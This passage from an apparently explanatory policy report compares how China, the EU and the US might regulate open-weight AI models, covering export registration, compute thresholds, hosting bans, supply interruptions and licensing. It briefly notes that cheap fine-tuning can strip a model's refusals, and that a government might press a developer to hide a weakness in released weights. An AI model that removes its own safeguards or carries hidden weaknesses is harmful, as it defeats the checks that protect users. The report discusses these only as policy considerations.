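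The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Until they do, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 23 October, and MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That model has 2.8 trillion weights, so the proposed limit has not stopped the release of large models.

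An automatic licence places little burden on developers, but it lets officials know which models are about to leave the country, and they could later stop granting it automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. The limit of 2 trillion weights is easy to check but crude. A developer could avoid it with a very capable model of 1.9 trillion weights, though officials might still catch that model under the separate test for capabilities.

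### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties. They lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack if it poses systemic risk.

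A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in pretraining as

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as K3.1 Pro does, would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The exemption therefore probably covers small and medium-sized open models but not those near the frontier.

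The licence also matters. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is not free and open-source if its licence forbids commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. Moonshot wants companies that host K3 to sign a contract with it, so K3 would probably not qualify even if it were much smaller.

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe, and ordering the company to withdraw a model would leave existing copies in use. The Commission has more influence over foreign developers that want European customers.

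A developer can also exclude the EU from a model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although they could use products that others had built on the model. If a firm builds a model with such an exclusion into a product and sells it in the EU, then under the guidelines that firm counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the computing power used for the modification reaches a third of that used to train the original. Suppose the invoice supplier fine-tunes K3.1 Pro on 10 million tokens of letters, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. If training the original took 10²⁵, the supplier would have to do about half a million times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. The threshold spares small firms duties they could not fulfil, but it also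 spares a person who uses the same amount of computing to remove a model's refusals. Other laws may still punish what that person does with the altered model.

### Websites that distribute models

A government can order a website such as Hugging Face to remove a model, but this deters only casual users. The government would also have to decide what to do about models that others have built from the original. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 such descendants on Hugging Face. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The website could delete every descendant without checking, but that would remove models that many people use for harmless purposes, such as the one Singapore's national AI programme has built on Qwen.

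### Companies that rent out models

Most firms that use a model as large as K3.1 Pro have to rent it from cloud companies, so a rule for those companies would affect most of its users. A government could require them to verify their customers' identity or to watch for abuse, as providers of closed models can. It could also forbid them to offer certain models.

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Peter Harrell, an expert on export controls and a former Biden administration official, thought courts might not allow a ban on downloading and running one. They might treat the download as an exempt transfer of information, according to the newsletter Interconnected. A company that needs a contract with the Chinese developer Moonshot to host its models is in a weaker position, because US officials have more power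 over business transactions with foreign companies.

Moonshot has made K3 easier to ban by trying to earn money from it. Alibaba also sought a share of hosts' revenue when it published weights for the largest Qwen 3.8 model. A developer that asked for nothing in return would give American officials less to regulate but would have less money for its next model.

A ban on hosting open-weight models would not stop people, including criminals, who run them on their own hardware or rent from hosts abroad. Lawful customers would have to switch models, and a firm's model fees could double if it moved from K3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 5.5.

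### Firms that use models

A government can regulate how models are used without regulating the models. For example, it could require banks to have a person approve any large payment that a model proposes. This rule would still work after new models came out, and it would apply equally to American and Chinese models. It wouldn't restrain a fraudster who runs an agent, but it could make it harder for the fraudster to steal from victims.

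Officials in Washington have also discussed labels showing a model's country of origin. A label would help customers who want to avoid Chinese models, but it would need a rule for mixed cases. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen, a Chinese model, and sells the result inside accounting software, a label naming only one country would be misleading or incomplete. Naming the original model and the company that changed it would give customers more information and help supervisors find firms that depend on the same weights.

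### When a model disappears overnight

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, although the order was not aimed at them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The models returned on 1 July.

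Suppose the supplier's agent had used Fable 5, and each day without it cost $3,000 in overtime and late refunds. The 19-day interruption would have cost $57,000. If keeping a second model tested and ready costs $5,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about 9%. There have been too few such orders for the supplier to tell whether the chance is 2% or 20%, but it can still decide whether being protected in either case is worth $5,000 a year.

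The supplier would have to test the second model with its own tools and instructions, since an agent may behave differently when its model changes. It should also check where the second provider is based, because a backup from another American company could be subject to the same kind of order. China's draft would not affect API access, but officials could change that before the final version.

The comparable danger with an open model is that its developer may stop publishing the weights of new versions. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster thinks this was probably for business reasons, since Alibaba also sells cloud services. A firm whose agent ran on older Qwen weights could have kept using them, but it would have had to rent the new model from Alibaba or go without the improvements. Alibaba published weights again with Qwen 3.8.

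Clear rules reduce this risk even when they are strict. The founder of an AI startup told 财联社 that, before the October draft, small companies had to guess what the law allowed and were cautious about selling abroad. After DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, an account linked to Chinese state television said that AI companies could carry on business as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). That reassurance gives companies less certainty than a final rule would, because the registration system is temporary.

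### How far a copy protects its owner

Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang give the threat of losing access to a model as a reason to favour open weights. A domestic closed model keeps data in the country and lets regulators inspect the service, but its provider can still cut off a customer. A government office that holds the weights can keep running the model offline as long as it has working computers. The same reasoning applies to a European hospital that worries the US government could order its provider to cut it off.

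| Event | Closed model | Open-weight model rented from a host | Copy on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's government cuts off foreign users | The service stops | The service continues if the host is beyond that government's reach | The model keeps working |
| The developer stops publishing weights | The service can continue and improve | The host keeps the old version | The firm keeps the old version |
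| The firm's own government bans the model | The service stops | Lawful hosts stop offering it | The firm must stop or break the law |
| Someone discovers a serious flaw | The provider can fix it for everyone | The host can install a fix, if there is one | The firm must find and install a fix |

Owning a copy of a model's weights protects a firm much better against foreign governments than against its own. A bank is unlikely to keep using a model its own government has banned just because nobody can delete the bank's copy. The protection also weakens over time, as attackers find new ways to exploit the model and the old version gets no fixes. The firm could pay someone to maintain it, though few small firms would find that worthwhile.

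Few firms have the hardware to run the largest models themselves, which limits the protection further. A smaller model that fits on the supplier's own machine may be a better backup than a stronger one that it has to rent.

### Bans, licences, tests or no new rules

Supporters of a ban on Chinese models can argue that American firms should not depend on a rival power. The Chinese government might pressure a developer to hide a weakness in the weights, and testers might miss it. Running the model on American computers keeps customers' data away from the developer but does not remove a hidden weakness. However, a ban on use by American firms would barely affect the criminals who worry Amodei, since they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Amodei opposes such a ban even though it would protect Anthropic from competition, which makes his objection more credible. But Anthropic would benefit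 commercially from the chip controls and distillation measures he supports.

A ban on publishing dangerous models, whatever their origin, is easier to justify because it would take effect before people can copy the weights. The Chinese scholar Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang cite, would forbid developers to publish weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The restriction on weapons is fairly narrow, but the one on software flaws could cover almost every strong programming model, because programmers also need to find flaws in order to fix them. Developers would then have to withhold tools that many defenders use.

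Licensing lets officials judge each release instead of banning a whole class of models. They could approve a model for vetted laboratories first, or require more tests before the developer publishes it. But licensing depends on the judgment of officials, who may be slow, badly informed or under political pressure. The June order took effect before Anthropic had a way to comply without shutting everyone out. And if one country refuses a licence while a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, the refusal puts the first country's developers and users at a serious disadvantage and prevents little misuse.

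Mandatory testing would replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Amodei wants to test whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. But no test can prove a model safe, so a regulator must still decide how much danger to accept. A testing law that lets the regulator stop releases is therefore a form of licensing. Writing the threshold into the law would at least limit officials' discretion.

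The companies behind the July letter want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would hold back competition or drive innovation abroad. They ask it to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They prefer protections tied to demonstrated harms. That approach is sensible for products that their makers can recall, but open weights can't be recalled once released, so a harm may be demonstrated only after it is too late to prevent it.

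Webster describes why waiting may be less reckless for China than it looks. If American developers are about six months ahead, they should encounter new dangers before Chinese developers do, and Chinese officials could then block the next open release or require changes. This works only if American developers notice the danger and disclose it in time, and with K3.1 Pro they would have had 64 days rather than six months.
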